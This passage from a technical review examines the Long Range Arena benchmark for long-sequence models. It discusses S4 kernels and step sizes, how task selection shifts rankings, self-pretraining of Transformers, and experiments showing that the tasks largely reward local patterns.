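| S4 | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| S4D-DFouT | 61.9 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| S5 | 62.2 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 87.5 |
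| HOPE-SSM | 62.6 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 88.7 | 95.7 | 98.5 | 87.9 |
| S4D-FT | 62.8 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 88.3 |

The 0.05-point difference between MEGA and S4D-FT is too small to rank them, since S4's score on a single task typically varies by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs. ListOps, where the best models in the table still score below 63%, accounts for more than half of the gap between S4D-FT's average and 100%.

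Several papers from 2026 report only part of the suite. *WaveSSM* introduces SSMs that beat S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, but none could handle Path-X and some failed on Pathfinder. *Naju* reports an average of 72.5% on the five shorter tasks for a new SSM, against 69.6% for Mamba under the same training recipe. S4 averages 84.0% on those tasks, though with a different configuration and recipe, so a model can lead the table in one of these papers with a score well below S4's. *LapMerge* and *FLARE++* also leave out Path-X, and *FLARE++* compares only attention-based models.

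### How S4 learned Path-X

To see what S4 had learned, Gu and colleagues reshaped its kernels into images. Each kernel has 16,384 weights, one for each distance back in the sequence, which fill a 128 × 128 grid. The weight on the pixel k steps back goes into row ⌊k/128⌋ and column k mod 128. The large weights were in just a few rows in the first layer, but in the last layer they covered the whole image in patterns that followed its columns.

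As with flattened photographs, a wave that repeats once per row, here every 128 steps, appears as a vertical stripe. A wave that repeats every 64 steps makes two vertical stripes, and one that repeats every 129 steps makes a diagonal. The stripe covers only a few rows if the wave fades quickly, and the full height of the picture if it fades slowly.

Gu and colleagues take the last-layer kernels as confirmation that S4 learns long-range dependencies. The kernels show that the model had learned the image's width and could use pixels far apart, but not how much of its accuracy depends on the distant weights. Measuring this requires retraining with shorter kernels, as Solozabal and colleagues did on sCIFAR.

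As with raw speech, the initial step size Δ determines how slowly the waves fade. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, explain its role. The recurrence depends on Δ only through the products ΔA and ΔB, so dividing Δ by ten slows the whole system tenfold. S4's kernels weight the past by a curve that falls off as exp(−kΔ) over k steps. The average distance under this curve is about

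1/Δ steps

S4's default step sizes, 0.001 to 0.1, correspond to average distances of 10 to 1,000 steps. This suits a picture of 1,024 pixels, but in Path-X 1,000 steps cover fewer than eight of the 128 rows. Gu and colleagues lowered the step sizes for Path-X, and the S4D paper's settings range from 0.0001 to 0.01, or 100 to 10,000 steps. With the lower minimum, an S4D component can retain 44% of its value over the whole picture instead of about 0.03%.

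In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the model learned Path-X in only some runs when the minimum step size was too small. They got the best results from a wide range of step sizes, which may let different parts of the model pick up features at different scales.

A poor choice of step size can look like a limitation of the design. In the S4D paper, S4D-Lin stayed at chance on Path-X, even with the lower range of step sizes. Solozabal and colleagues later reached 96.02% with the same kind of model, using local patterns they had seen in kernels trained on photographs to help choose its step size. This score would raise S4D-Lin's average from the published 78.39% to 86.06%, almost the same as S4's.

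Some SSMs don't seem to need the lower range. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) appears to keep a minimum of 0.001 for Path-X in its S5-based models. Oscillation also matters. According to *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (2026), a version of S4D whose state can fade but not oscillate fails on Path-X. The developers of the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a related model, found it crucial to restrict the initial frequencies. Lowering Δ slows both the oscillation and the fading, so the benefit may come from either or both.

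S4D-DFouT, the initialization that sets fading and frequency separately, learned Path-X without task-specific tuning. It also reached 87.89% on PathX-256, a version with 256-by-256 pictures and 65,536 steps. Solozabal and colleagues describe this as the first success at that length by a model trained from scratch.

### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

In 2021, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues pointed out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that leaving out one LRA task can change which three models come top. In the original scores, BigBird, the original Transformer and Longformer have the highest averages across all five tasks. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer rises from eighth place to first with 59.78%, followed by Performer with 59.76% and BigBird with 59.75%.

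ListOps has this effect because it splits the models into two groups. Seven score between 33% and 38%, and the other four between 15% and 19%. Being in the higher group adds about four points to a model's five-task average, which is nearly the whole range of averages when local attention is excluded. Most models score close together on each of the other tasks. If any one of those tasks is left out, the same three models stay at the top, although the original Transformer moves ahead of BigBird without Pathfinder.

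The ranking of newer models can also depend on which tasks are averaged. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists five-task averages of 84.0% for S4 and 73.9% for S7, an SSM whose state update depends on the input. S7 is ahead on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, averaging 80.9% across the three against 79.1% for S4. S4 leads overall only because it is more than 27 points ahead on each of the two picture tasks. *SeRpEnt* (2025) reports only the three tasks without pictures. That selection may be reasonable for a design meant for text, but it would place S7 above S4.

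*Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence* (2026) covers Image, ListOps, Text and Retrieval. Its new recurrent model, SPARC, leads on Retrieval and, by about two points, on Image. An ordinary GRU leads by about six points on ListOps and four on Text. The GRU would come first on a simple average of the four tasks, with 66.1% against SPARC's 64.5%.

A model's average score also depends on how failures are counted. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of SSMs, notes that some published averages leave out Path-X, some count a failure on it as 50%, and others count it as zero. S4D-Lin, which originally failed on Path-X, would average 84.1%, 78.4% or 70.1%, respectively. This 14-point range is far larger than the two-point gap between S4 and MEGA.

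Even a complete six-task average is hard to interpret as a measure of long-range ability. Random guessing scores 36.7% because four of the tasks have only two classes. If each task's score is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect accuracy as 100%, the original Transformer averages 25% and S4 80%. Three of the six tasks use flattened images, and two of those are the same puzzle at different sizes. Equal weighting is also a choice. A six-point gain on either ListOps or Path-X raises the average by one point, although ListOps tests the ability to work through nested operations and Path-X tests the ability to trace a line.

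## A retest after pretraining on the task's own data

Nearly all the scores so far come from training from scratch, in which a model starts with random weights and learns only from labelled examples. Transformers trained this way did poorly on the Long Range Arena. Elsewhere, Transformers pretrained on large datasets were summarizing long texts, completing code and predicting how proteins fold, all of which involve distant dependencies. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) asked whether the training method explained the difference. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

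Amos and colleagues used self-pretraining to keep outside data from affecting the comparison. The model first learns, without labels, to predict parts of the inputs in the task's own training set. It then trains on the labels as usual, starting from the pretrained weights.

They tried two kinds of prediction. In the masked version, a bidirectional model reconstructs hidden steps from the visible steps on both sides. They hid 50% of the pixels in images, 15% of the characters in text, 10% of the symbols in ListOps and 25% of the samples in speech and vital-sign recordings. In the causal version, the model predicts each step from the earlier ones, which requires no masking.

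Full attention was too computationally demanding for Path-X and raw speech, so the Transformers split each sequence into blocks of 4,096 steps (4,000 for speech), and each step attended only to its own block and the adjacent ones. Both inputs make four blocks, so information needs three layers to get from the first block to the last. The Transformers had enough layers for this, four or five on these tasks, but they lost the direct connection between distant steps that full attention provides.

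### Four scores for the Transformer

The table shows average LRA accuracy over all six tasks, in percent. The 53.66% is the original result from Tay and colleagues, with Path-X counted as 50%.

| Transformer | From scratch | Masked self-pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size and position codes | 53.66 | 81.34 | 27.7 |
| Larger on most tasks, rotary position encoding | 74.28 | 86.21 | 11.9 |
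| Gain | 20.6 | 4.9 | |

The top row comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining, because Amos and colleagues kept the original model sizes. Accuracy rose on every task, with gains ranging from 17 points on Pathfinder to 38 on Path-X. Causal pretraining did about as well, averaging 81.81%. But the two scores in the row come from different software and tuning. The original models took their answer from a step added to the sequence, while the new ones used the average, the maximum or the last of the outputs.

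A later replication helps to separate these effects. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) ran the original-size Transformer with the newer software on every task except Path-X. Trained from scratch, it averaged 60.0%, compared with 54.4% in the original results. Most of that difference came from Retrieval. Self-pretraining raised the average to 78.0%, so about 18 of the 24 points gained since 2020 on these five tasks remain when the from-scratch and self-pretrained models share a set-up.

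On Image, the larger model has six layers of 256 features instead of three layers of 64. It also uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position before attention compares them, so that the comparison depends on the distance between two steps. Model size stayed the same on ListOps and Text, yet accuracy from scratch rose from 36.4% to 47.9% on ListOps and from 64.3% to 79.1% on Text. Size can't explain those gains, although tuning may have contributed alongside the encoding. The larger model also learned Path-X from scratch, with 84.7% accuracy, which adds almost six points to its average.

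Even these newer baselines are uncertain. Amos and colleagues report 68.5% on Image for a rotary Transformer with about 100,000 parameters trained from scratch, while Coser and colleagues got 48.7% with a model of about the same size.

Pretraining adds 27.7 points to the original model's score but only 11.9 to the larger model's. The changes to size and position encoding add 20.6 points without pretraining and 4.9 with it. Because the improvements overlap, the share of the old gap attributed to each depends on which is counted first.

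The paper's best-known comparison is between the Transformer's 86.21% and S4's 86.09%, but only the Transformer had self-pretraining. Amos and colleagues list an average of 86.75% for S4 with self-pretraining, although its six task scores average 86.93%. With both models self-pretrained, S4 leads by less than one point, down from 32 without self-pretraining. The Transformer is ahead on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, while S4 is ahead on the three picture tasks, with a four-point lead on Path-X.

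The gap between S4 and the Transformer also depends on model size. On Image, with both models self-pretrained, S4 led by 9.0 points at 100,000 parameters and by 2.2 points at 10 million, so the near-tie applies to fairly large models.

Pretraining on outside text helped less than pretraining on the task's own data. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model trained on a large text collection, and compared it with the same network started from random weights. Their published averages treat Path-X differently for the two versions, so the averages here cover only the other five tasks. The pretrained version averages 71.6% and the randomly initialized one 62.8%, while the larger self-pretrained Transformer averages 84.9%. Oddly, training on text raised Pythia's accuracy on Image by 15 points.

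### Photographs, speech and vital signs

Amos and colleagues repeated the comparison on sCIFAR and SC35, with rotary Transformers built to match S4's size. The scores are in percent.

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sCIFAR | 79.41 | 90.29 | 91.13 | 91.67 |
| SC35, bidirectional | 86.93 | 91.49 | 96.08 | 96.52 |
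| SC35, causal | 84.55 | 86.13 | 93.60 | 95.09 |

On sCIFAR, pretraining reduced S4's lead over the Transformer from 11.7 points to 1.4. Even without pretraining, the Transformer scored 17 points above the 62.2% that papers had cited since 2018, so more than half of S4's published lead on this task came from a weak baseline.

The results were different on speech, where the gap between bidirectional models narrowed from 9.2 points to 5.0 and the self-pretrained Transformer still made about two and a half times as many errors as S4. With causal models, the gap barely changed. The prediction task may have been too easy, because neighbouring audio samples are usually close in value and a model can fill in many missing ones by interpolation without learning anything about words. Block attention may also have held the Transformer back. Amos and colleagues don't test either explanation, so S4's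 remaining advantage could come from its design or from a form of pretraining poorly suited to waveforms.

On the BIDMC vital signs, self-pretraining made the Transformer worse. Its R² for breathing rate fell from 0.981 to 0.956, so the unexplained share of variation more than doubled. Amos and colleagues describe the baselines as already nearly perfect, which leaves little room for improvement but doesn't explain a decline.

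More surprisingly, the Transformer trained from scratch reached an R² of 0.998 for heart rate. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, this is an error of about 0.7 beats, whereas the older published error was 12.2. The new experiments rescaled the target values to lie between −1 and 1, because pretrained models did very badly without this. The same step may explain why the Transformer trained from scratch did so much better than before.

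### PathX-256 and a simpler recurrence

On PathX-256, the 65,536-step version of Path-X, self-pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1%. The table has no Transformer score because Amos and colleagues found the experiment computationally infeasible, so the missing score isn't evidence about what a version of attention that needs less compute could learn.

They presented 87.1% as a large improvement on the best published result, 63.1% from a Transformer with sparse attention. But Fu, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Hardware-Efficient Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling*, had already reported 92.2% for a convolutional model trained for ten hours without self-pretraining. Their result also predates the 87.9% that Solozabal and colleagues described as the first success from scratch. By November 2023, *FlashFFTConv* had reported a convolutional model that solved a 512-by-512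 version, in which each sequence is about 262,000 steps long. Self-pretraining clearly helped S4 on these longer drawings, but other models learned them without it.

Amos and colleagues also tested how much of S4's design still helps after self-pretraining. They compared S4 with a diagonal linear recurrent network (DLR). Like S4D, DLR has a diagonal matrix A, but it learns A directly, without a step size Δ, and fixes B to a column of ones.

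Each model started with either the values its developers recommend for long-range memory or small random values. The table gives average accuracy on ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X, calculated from the task scores.

| Model | Starting values | From scratch (%) | Self-pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Recommended | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| S4 | Random | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| DLR | Recommended | 77.3 | 83.5 |
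| DLR | Random | 55.0 | 80.6 |

The range shrank from 28 points to four. On Path-X, the randomly initialized DLR went from chance to 94.6%, so predicting missing pixels was enough for it to find timescales that researchers had otherwise set by hand. S4's learned kernels also differed between tasks. On Text, they were more concentrated on nearby characters than S4's usual initial kernels, and on Path-X their peaks again matched the image's rows.

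Constraining the kernel weights can also substitute for a careful design. Fu and colleagues trained convolutions from scratch with a separate, randomly initialized weight for every distance, and these averaged 69.5% on the LRA. Adding an operation that shrinks the weights and sets the smallest to zero raised the average to 86.1%, the same as S4's.

### Whether extra computation explains the gains

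Self-pretraining adds a stage of training, so the gains might come from the extra computation alone. To check this, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the training data at 150 for Image and 30 for Text, and varied how many went to pretraining. The scores are in percent.

| Share of passes used for pretraining | Transformer, Image | Transformer, Text | S4, Image | S4, Text |
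|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.04 | 79.08 | 87.83 | 87.51 |
| 20% | 84.45 | 90.20 | 87.15 | 89.50 |
| 40% | 84.95 | 90.56 | 87.72 | 89.10 |
| 60% | 84.32 | 90.65 | 87.63 | 88.87 |

On Text and Image, the Transformer gained 9 to 12 points even when more than half of its training used no labels. S4 gained up to two points on Text and did slightly worse on Image. Extra computation doesn't explain the Transformer's improvement on these two tasks.

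The result might differ on Pathfinder, where a fixed budget could shrink the gain from pretraining or even favour training from scratch. In the replication by Coser and colleagues, ten passes of pretraining gave nearly the full benefit on Image and ListOps, but raised Pathfinder accuracy only from 67% to 71%. Pathfinder accuracy was still only 73% after 100 passes, then reached 85% after 200.

For Path-X, Amos and colleagues only briefly compare accuracy on the training examples. A Transformer trained from scratch for two days on four processors stayed below 52%, while one pretrained for a day and fine-tuned for another reached at least 78%. These figures are presumably for the original-size model, since the larger one did learn Path-X from scratch.

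Training time is still a practical objection. With 200 passes of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning, the full procedure takes three times as long as training from scratch. On the hardware Coser and colleagues used, training on ListOps would take about 95 hours instead of 32. Stopping pretraining after ten passes would add only about three hours to the 32 and keep almost all of the gain.

### What the Transformer learns before it gets labels

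Self-pretraining raised the original-size Transformer's accuracy on ListOps from 36.4% to 59.8%. The digits in ListOps are random, so a model can rarely work out a missing one from the rest of the expression. The benefit therefore can't come mainly from predicting the missing symbols correctly.

Coser and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch with all the attention weights frozen at their random starting values. Accuracy stayed the same on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, rose by three points on Image, and fell to chance on Pathfinder. So on four of the five tasks, learning from labels had not usefully changed how the model combined distant steps. The low LRA scores of Transformers trained from scratch are poor evidence about what attention can do, because the models had hardly learned to use it.

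The query and key weight matrices in each attention layer determine which steps attend to which. In a one-layer model on Image, self-pretraining raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.3%. Copying only the pretrained query and key matrices into an otherwise randomly initialized model gave 60.7% after fine-tuning, while copying all the other pretrained weights instead gave 50.2%. Deeper models needed more than these matrices, possibly because each layer's attention depends on the output of the layers before it.

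The pretrained matrices made each step attend mostly to its neighbours. This fits the overlap in the earlier averages, since rotary encoding also makes it easier for attention to use relative distance. Coser and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why labels alone might not teach this pattern. Suppose that step i gives weight aᵢⱼ to input xⱼ, and the model averages the outputs of all L steps before choosing a label. The average is

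(1/L) Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, where cⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

so it depends only on the total weight cⱼ that each input receives. At the start of training, every weight is about 1/L and every total is about 1. If all steps shift a little weight from distant inputs to nearby ones, each input gains from its neighbours what it loses elsewhere. Except near the ends of the sequence, the totals stay at 1, the average doesn't change, and the labels provide no gradient towards the new pattern. Reconstruction compares the output with the input separately at each step, so the shift reduces the error as soon as neighbouring inputs resemble each other.

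The proof covers only a simplified attention layer at the start of training, and the nonlinear layers in a real Transformer would let some signal from the labels through. The proof also can't be the whole explanation, because building in a preference for neighbours doesn't replace pretraining. When training from scratch on Image, adding a distance penalty to the usual position codes raised accuracy from 50% to 59%, well short of the 72% with self-pretraining. On Pathfinder, none of the seven position schemes that Coser and colleagues tried from scratch got above 68%.

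The two groups also disagree about how pretraining helps. Amos and colleagues credit better generalization, because most of their models trained from scratch already fitted the training data almost perfectly. Coser and colleagues emphasize that pretraining makes the training data easier to fit, though their results support both explanations. In their three-layer model on Image, accuracy rose from 88% to 96% on the training examples and from 50% to 72% on held-out ones, so much of the gain was in generalization. With one layer, accuracy on the training examples rose more, from 69% to 93%.

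Most of the benefit depends on pretraining on the task's own data. The Image model gained 22 points from pretraining on its own photographs but only seven from pretraining on Pathfinder drawings. The Pathfinder model gained 18 points from its own drawings and one from the photographs.

### The case for training from scratch

Amos and colleagues conclude that training from scratch grossly overestimates the differences between designs. But how well a design learns from labels alone is arguably worth measuring too. S4 reached 86% on the LRA in a single stage of training, which avoids having to choose a prediction task, masking ratio or pretraining length. Someone who wants a small classifier for sensor data may care more about this than about how well a Transformer could do after pretraining.

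S4 benefited most from self-pretraining when labelled examples were scarce, even though that is when this advantage might seem most useful. Amos and colleagues cut the Image and Text training sets to as little as 0.5% of their size, which leaves about 225 photographs or 125 reviews. The relative gains, modest with the full data, grew to as much as 30% on the smaller sets. However, they kept the number of pretraining updates fixed, so the model went through the smallest set of photographs more than 2,000 times before training on any labels. Coser and colleagues also found that self-pretraining raised Transformers' average accuracy from 92.1% to 95.1% on four small collections of hand-movement and heart recordings.

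Balestriero and Huang (2024) report contrary evidence from much larger models in *For Perception Tasks*. They found that next-token pretraining often adds little to final performance on perception tasks, and that language models with billions of parameters, trained from random weights on a few thousand examples, could still predict accurately on new data. Transformers trained from scratch therefore do not always perform poorly, even on small datasets.

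Pretraining also isn't a neutral way to compare designs. The same 25% masking accompanied a gain on speech and a loss on vital signs, and another prediction task might change which model benefits more. Miralles-González and colleagues agree that a benchmark should separate how efficiently a model learns from how well it handles long-range dependencies. But they object to a separate pretraining phase because it adds computation and risks representation collapse, in which a model represents different inputs in nearly the same way. They got similar gains for Transformers by augmenting the data and, on text, by training on reconstruction and labels together.

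When a model is trained from scratch, a high score is more informative than a low one. S4's 96% on Path-X shows that the model can learn the task from labels. A Transformer's 50% could mean that it can't represent the solution, or only that training on the labels didn't find it, and the later results favour the second explanation.

Some developers still compare new forms of attention using the official LRA training settings. *LUNA* (2025), for example, keeps those settings and replaces only the attention module, so that the comparison is fair. But if models trained this way do as well with frozen random attention as with trained attention on most of the tasks, the benchmark may be a weak test of the attention module.

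## A retest with models that see only nearby input

Self-pretraining taught Transformers to attend mostly to neighbouring steps, and their scores rose. That suggests nearby steps contain most of the information the Long Range Arena tasks need. In January 2025, Miralles-González and colleagues tested the idea with networks that can't combine distant inputs. They trained convolutional networks on the five shorter tasks and varied the kernel width from 5 to 61.

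Such a network's reach in each direction is half the kernel width, rounded down, times the number of layers. On Text, four layers with kernels of width 7 reach 3 × 4 = 12 bytes each way, so each output position depends on a window of 25 bytes, about four English words. An output can depend on both ends of its window together, so the longest possible dependency range is twice the reach, or 24 bytes. The table gives accuracy in percent, with MEGA for comparison.

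| Kernel width | Reach, 6 layers | Image | Pathfinder | ListOps | Reach, 4 layers | Text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 8 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| 7 | 18 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 12 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| 11 | 30 | 64.5 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 20 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| 21 | 60 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 40 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| 31 | 90 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 60 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| 61 | 180 | 83.6 | 72.3 | 52.7 | 120 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
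| MEGA | Everything | 90.4 | 96.0 | 63.1 | Everything | 90.4 | 91.3 |

Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that a reach of 30 steps per layer gets fairly close to the best scores on every task. They support this with the ratio of each score to MEGA's, which makes results on two-class tasks look better than they are. On Pathfinder, 72.3% is three quarters of MEGA's score, but random guessing would reach 52% of it. When only accuracy above chance is compared, the results vary too much between tasks to support one conclusion about the whole suite. The best kernel for each task achieves 48% of MEGA's gain over chance on Pathfinder, 81% on ListOps, 92% on Image, 98% on Retrieval and 100% on Text.

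### Results by task

On Text, the model with a 25-byte window does as well as MEGA and almost four points better than S4. Even a 17-byte window is enough to score 89%. These results give no evidence that the published scores on film reviews depend on combining distant passages. The Retrieval result is nearly as clear, with less than one point between MEGA and the 25-byte model.

Widening the kernel beyond that worsens results on Text, probably because it also makes the network much larger and so more likely to overfit. Each layer has a separate weight for every offset and every pair of its 128 input and 256 output features, so four layers have about 0.9 million such weights with kernel 7 and 8 million with kernel 61. Because size increases along with reach, some of the improvement on Image may come from size.

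On Image, the largest gain, 15 points, comes from widening the kernel from 7 to 11. With kernel 11, the six layers reach 30 pixels each way, just short of the pixel directly below, 32 steps away. The network can still compare the two pixels because positions between them have both in range, but no position has its full ring of neighbours in range. With kernel 61, each position reaches more than five rows in each direction, yet the network still trails MEGA by seven points. This shortfall may have more to do with the type of convolution than with the lack of more distant pixels, since S4D kept its full accuracy on sCIFAR with kernels that limited its reach to 124 steps.

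On Pathfinder, by contrast, accuracy stays near chance up to kernel 31, whose window covers less than six of the 32 rows, and rises only with kernel 61, whose window covers about 11. The task may need longer dependencies, but the networks with shorter kernels could also have had difficulty learning it. The Pathfinder networks convolve their features in 32 separate groups, so they had one thirty-second as many convolution weights as the Image networks at the same width. A larger or deeper network with short kernels might learn to follow a line from dash to dash. The original Transformer, which could compare any two pixels directly, scored 71.4%, slightly less than the network with kernel 61.

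Accuracy on ListOps levels off near 53%, ten points below the best models. Miralles-González and colleagues also calculated how well a model could score by reading only the outermost operator. Answering 0 for a minimum, 9 for a maximum and 4 for a median scores about 36%, and always answering 0 or 9 scores about 17%. These scores match those of the two groups of Transformers in the original LRA results, so most of those models may have learned little more than one of these rules.

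The best models don't fully solve the task either. A Transformer with about 63% accuracy still performs at chance when the outermost operator is SUM_MOD. If the four operators are equally common, its accuracy on the other three must average about 81%. Its lead over the short-kernel networks could come from comparing numbers in distant parts of the expression. Miralles-González and colleagues do not establish how much of the 63% comes from local patterns.

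### Averaging at the end

A network with a 25-byte window can still use a whole review. According to the published settings, every convolutional network in the experiment averages its outputs over all positions before it chooses a label. With a linear classifier at the end, the score for a label is

(1/L) Σᵢ w · f(xᵢ₋ᵣ, …, xᵢ₊ᵣ) + b

where r is the reach, f is the network's output for one window, and w and b are the classifier's weights. This is an average of L separate local judgements. A complaint in the first sentence and another in the last both lower the score, even if 4,000 bytes lie between them. But an opening warning of irony can't change how the network reads the praise that follows.

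The experiment therefore limits how far apart inputs can interact, but the model can still use evidence from anywhere in the sequence. A nonlinear classifier after the averaging could also respond to two phrases occurring together in the same review, but not to their order or the distance between them, except through the windows at the edges.

*Optimizing Neural Network Scale for ECG Classification* (2023) describes the same arrangement for ten-second heart recordings, where small receptive fields also hold enough information to classify the signal. The paper adds that averaging helps less when the receptive fields are large, because the fields at different positions then cover much the same input.

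Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier, less strict test of locality in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*. They restricted each step of a two-layer Transformer to a window of neighbours, but added one global token, an extra step that exchanges information with every other step. Distant inputs could therefore still influence each other through that token. The model averaged 61.6% on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, against 61.7% for the best of the other attention methods, and needed less arithmetic. The result shows that these tasks don't require direct long-range attention, but the kernel experiment supports a stronger conclusion.

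Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, trained several models on flattened CIFAR-10 photographs. They took each model's answer from an extra step after the final pixel, so the model had to retain information from the pixels until that step. At test time, the researchers replaced the first or last 32 pixels with random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

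| Model | No noise | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| H3 (an earlier SSM) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| RWKV (a recurrent model) | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse of Mamba's accuracy to the exponential fading of SSM memory, which they prove also occurs when the multipliers depend on the input, as Mamba's do. Mamba probably still uses more than the bottom row, which could hardly be enough to label two thirds of the photographs correctly. Its training included no such noise, so a burst of it just before the answer may have swamped whatever the state still held from the rows above. H3's accuracy fell far less, so the size of the effect depends on the model's design.

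### Augmentation in place of pretraining

If the LRA tasks mostly reward local patterns, a Transformer's low scores might come from too little data to discover those patterns. Miralles-González and colleagues tried to fix this without a separate pretraining phase, using a different remedy for each kind of task:

- On Image, they varied the training photographs with a standard set of image transformations.
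- On ListOps, they shuffled the operands inside each list, which never changes the result.
- On Pathfinder, they added the suite's easy and intermediate drawings to the usual difficult ones and cut the number of passes from 200 to 67, so that the number of training steps stayed the same.
- On Text and Retrieval, they hid 30% of the characters and trained the model to restore them and predict the label at the same time.

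The table shows accuracy in percent for Transformers with and without these techniques. The last row comes from Amos and colleagues' self-pretraining experiments.

| Position codes and training | Image | Pathfinder | Text | Retrieval | ListOps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, ordinary training | 58.8 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 43.9 | 65.0 |
| Learned, with techniques | 67.9 | 90.5 | 64.5 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 69.5 |
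| Sine waves, with techniques | 85.5 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| Rotary, with techniques | 88.2 | 96.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 62.9 | 85.7 |
| Rotary, self-pretrained | 86.0 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 61.5 | 84.9 |

With rotary encoding, the techniques add almost 21 points and bring the Transformer to within 0.6 points of MEGA's published average of 86.25%. But they depend heavily on the position codes. With learned codes, which start without built-in information about distance, the average is 16 points lower. MEGA fell to 85.15% with the same techniques, which Miralles-González and colleagues attribute to possible differences from the original training procedure.

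Augmentation needs no pretraining, but it gives the model more outside help. Flipping a photograph requires knowing how its pixels fit into a grid, which the model isn't supposed to be given in the Image task. Shuffling operands teaches the model that their order doesn't matter, and the extra Pathfinder drawings triple the training set. Augmentation and self-pretraining both break the rules that Tay and colleagues set, but self-pretraining uses only the inputs already in the training set.

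Miralles-González and colleagues then asked whether SSMs need their constrained kernels. They trained gMLP, a network whose long convolutions freely learn a weight for every distance, with no built-in fading. With the same techniques, it averaged 86.0% on the five tasks, compared with 84.2% for S4 and 84.6% for S5. The two SSM averages were close to the published 84.0% and 85.2%. The researchers infer that the SSM designs made learning more efficient on these tasks but did not improve long-range modelling.

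That inference holds for the five tasks, with some reservations. The gMLP kernels were free in shape, but each layer had only two different kernels, or four on ListOps, repeated across 256 channels. This sharing is also a constraint, and it keeps the number of weights small. S5 trained for fewer passes on Retrieval because time ran short. Lack of computing power also kept Path-X out of the comparison, and that is the task on which the timescales of SSMs have made the most difference.

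### Locality and smoothness built into the model

Other researchers tried to identify which properties of SSM kernels matter by building them into simpler models. *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?* identifies two properties and builds both into a model called SGConv. The kernel has few free weights relative to its length, and its weights shrink with distance. SGConv divides a long kernel into sections that double in length, gives each section the same small number of weights, and interpolates them to fill the section. It usually halves the scale of the weights from one section to the next.

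For a text of 4,096 bytes, the published settings give 12 sections with two weights each, or 24 weights per kernel. The last section stretches two weights over the farthest 2,048 bytes at 1/2,048 of the first section's scale. Summed over its whole length, it still counts about as much as a nearer section. A single distant byte therefore has almost no influence, but the average over a long distant passage still affects the output. This suits film reviews, where the general tone of a distant paragraph is more useful than its exact letters.

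On Text, the researchers multiplied the weight at distance k by 1/kᵗ, varied t from 0 (no decay) to 2, and found that decay was crucial for good accuracy. On Path-X, however, a modified version scored about one point higher when they let some channels have no decay and initialized the kernels as cosine waves. The right amount of decay therefore depends on the task.

Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, applied the two ideas to attention. They first argue that Transformers have the capacity for these tasks but generalize poorly from a limited training set. Large Transformers reached nearly 100% accuracy when the validation examples were included in training, and a single attention layer with enough heads can reproduce any SSM layer.

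LaS ("local and smooth") attention makes two changes to the Transformer. It multiplies the comparison score between two steps by exp(−αD), where D is the distance between them and α differs from head to head. After turning the scores into weights, it averages each weight with its neighbours along the sequence. Neither change adds trainable parameters. Average accuracy on the five shorter tasks rises to 74.0%, compared with 54.4% for the original Transformer and 59.2% for a better-tuned one. This is still about ten points below S4, though LaS attention is causal and the S4 model in that comparison is bidirectional.

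Locality explains only part of the improvement. In tests on four tasks with attention limited to blocks of 128 steps, the distance factor alone gave 63.2%, smoothing alone 66.0%, and both together 68.5%. ALiBi, an existing method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, gave only 56.5%.

The formulas may explain this gap. ALiBi's penalty pushes the weight of a distant step towards zero. In LaS attention, a distant step's score shrinks to 0, which softmax turns into a weight of e⁰ = 1 before rescaling. Distant steps therefore keep some weight but become hard to tell apart. As in SGConv, the model can use an average of the distant steps but not their details.

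The block-limited version also provides a check on the kernel experiment. Compared with full LaS attention, it loses 0.2 points on Text, 1.7 on Retrieval, 5.5 on Image, 6.8 on ListOps and 27.0 on Pathfinder. The kernel experiment used a different kind of model and limited it in a different way, but the results broadly agree that Text depends least on distant input and Pathfinder most.

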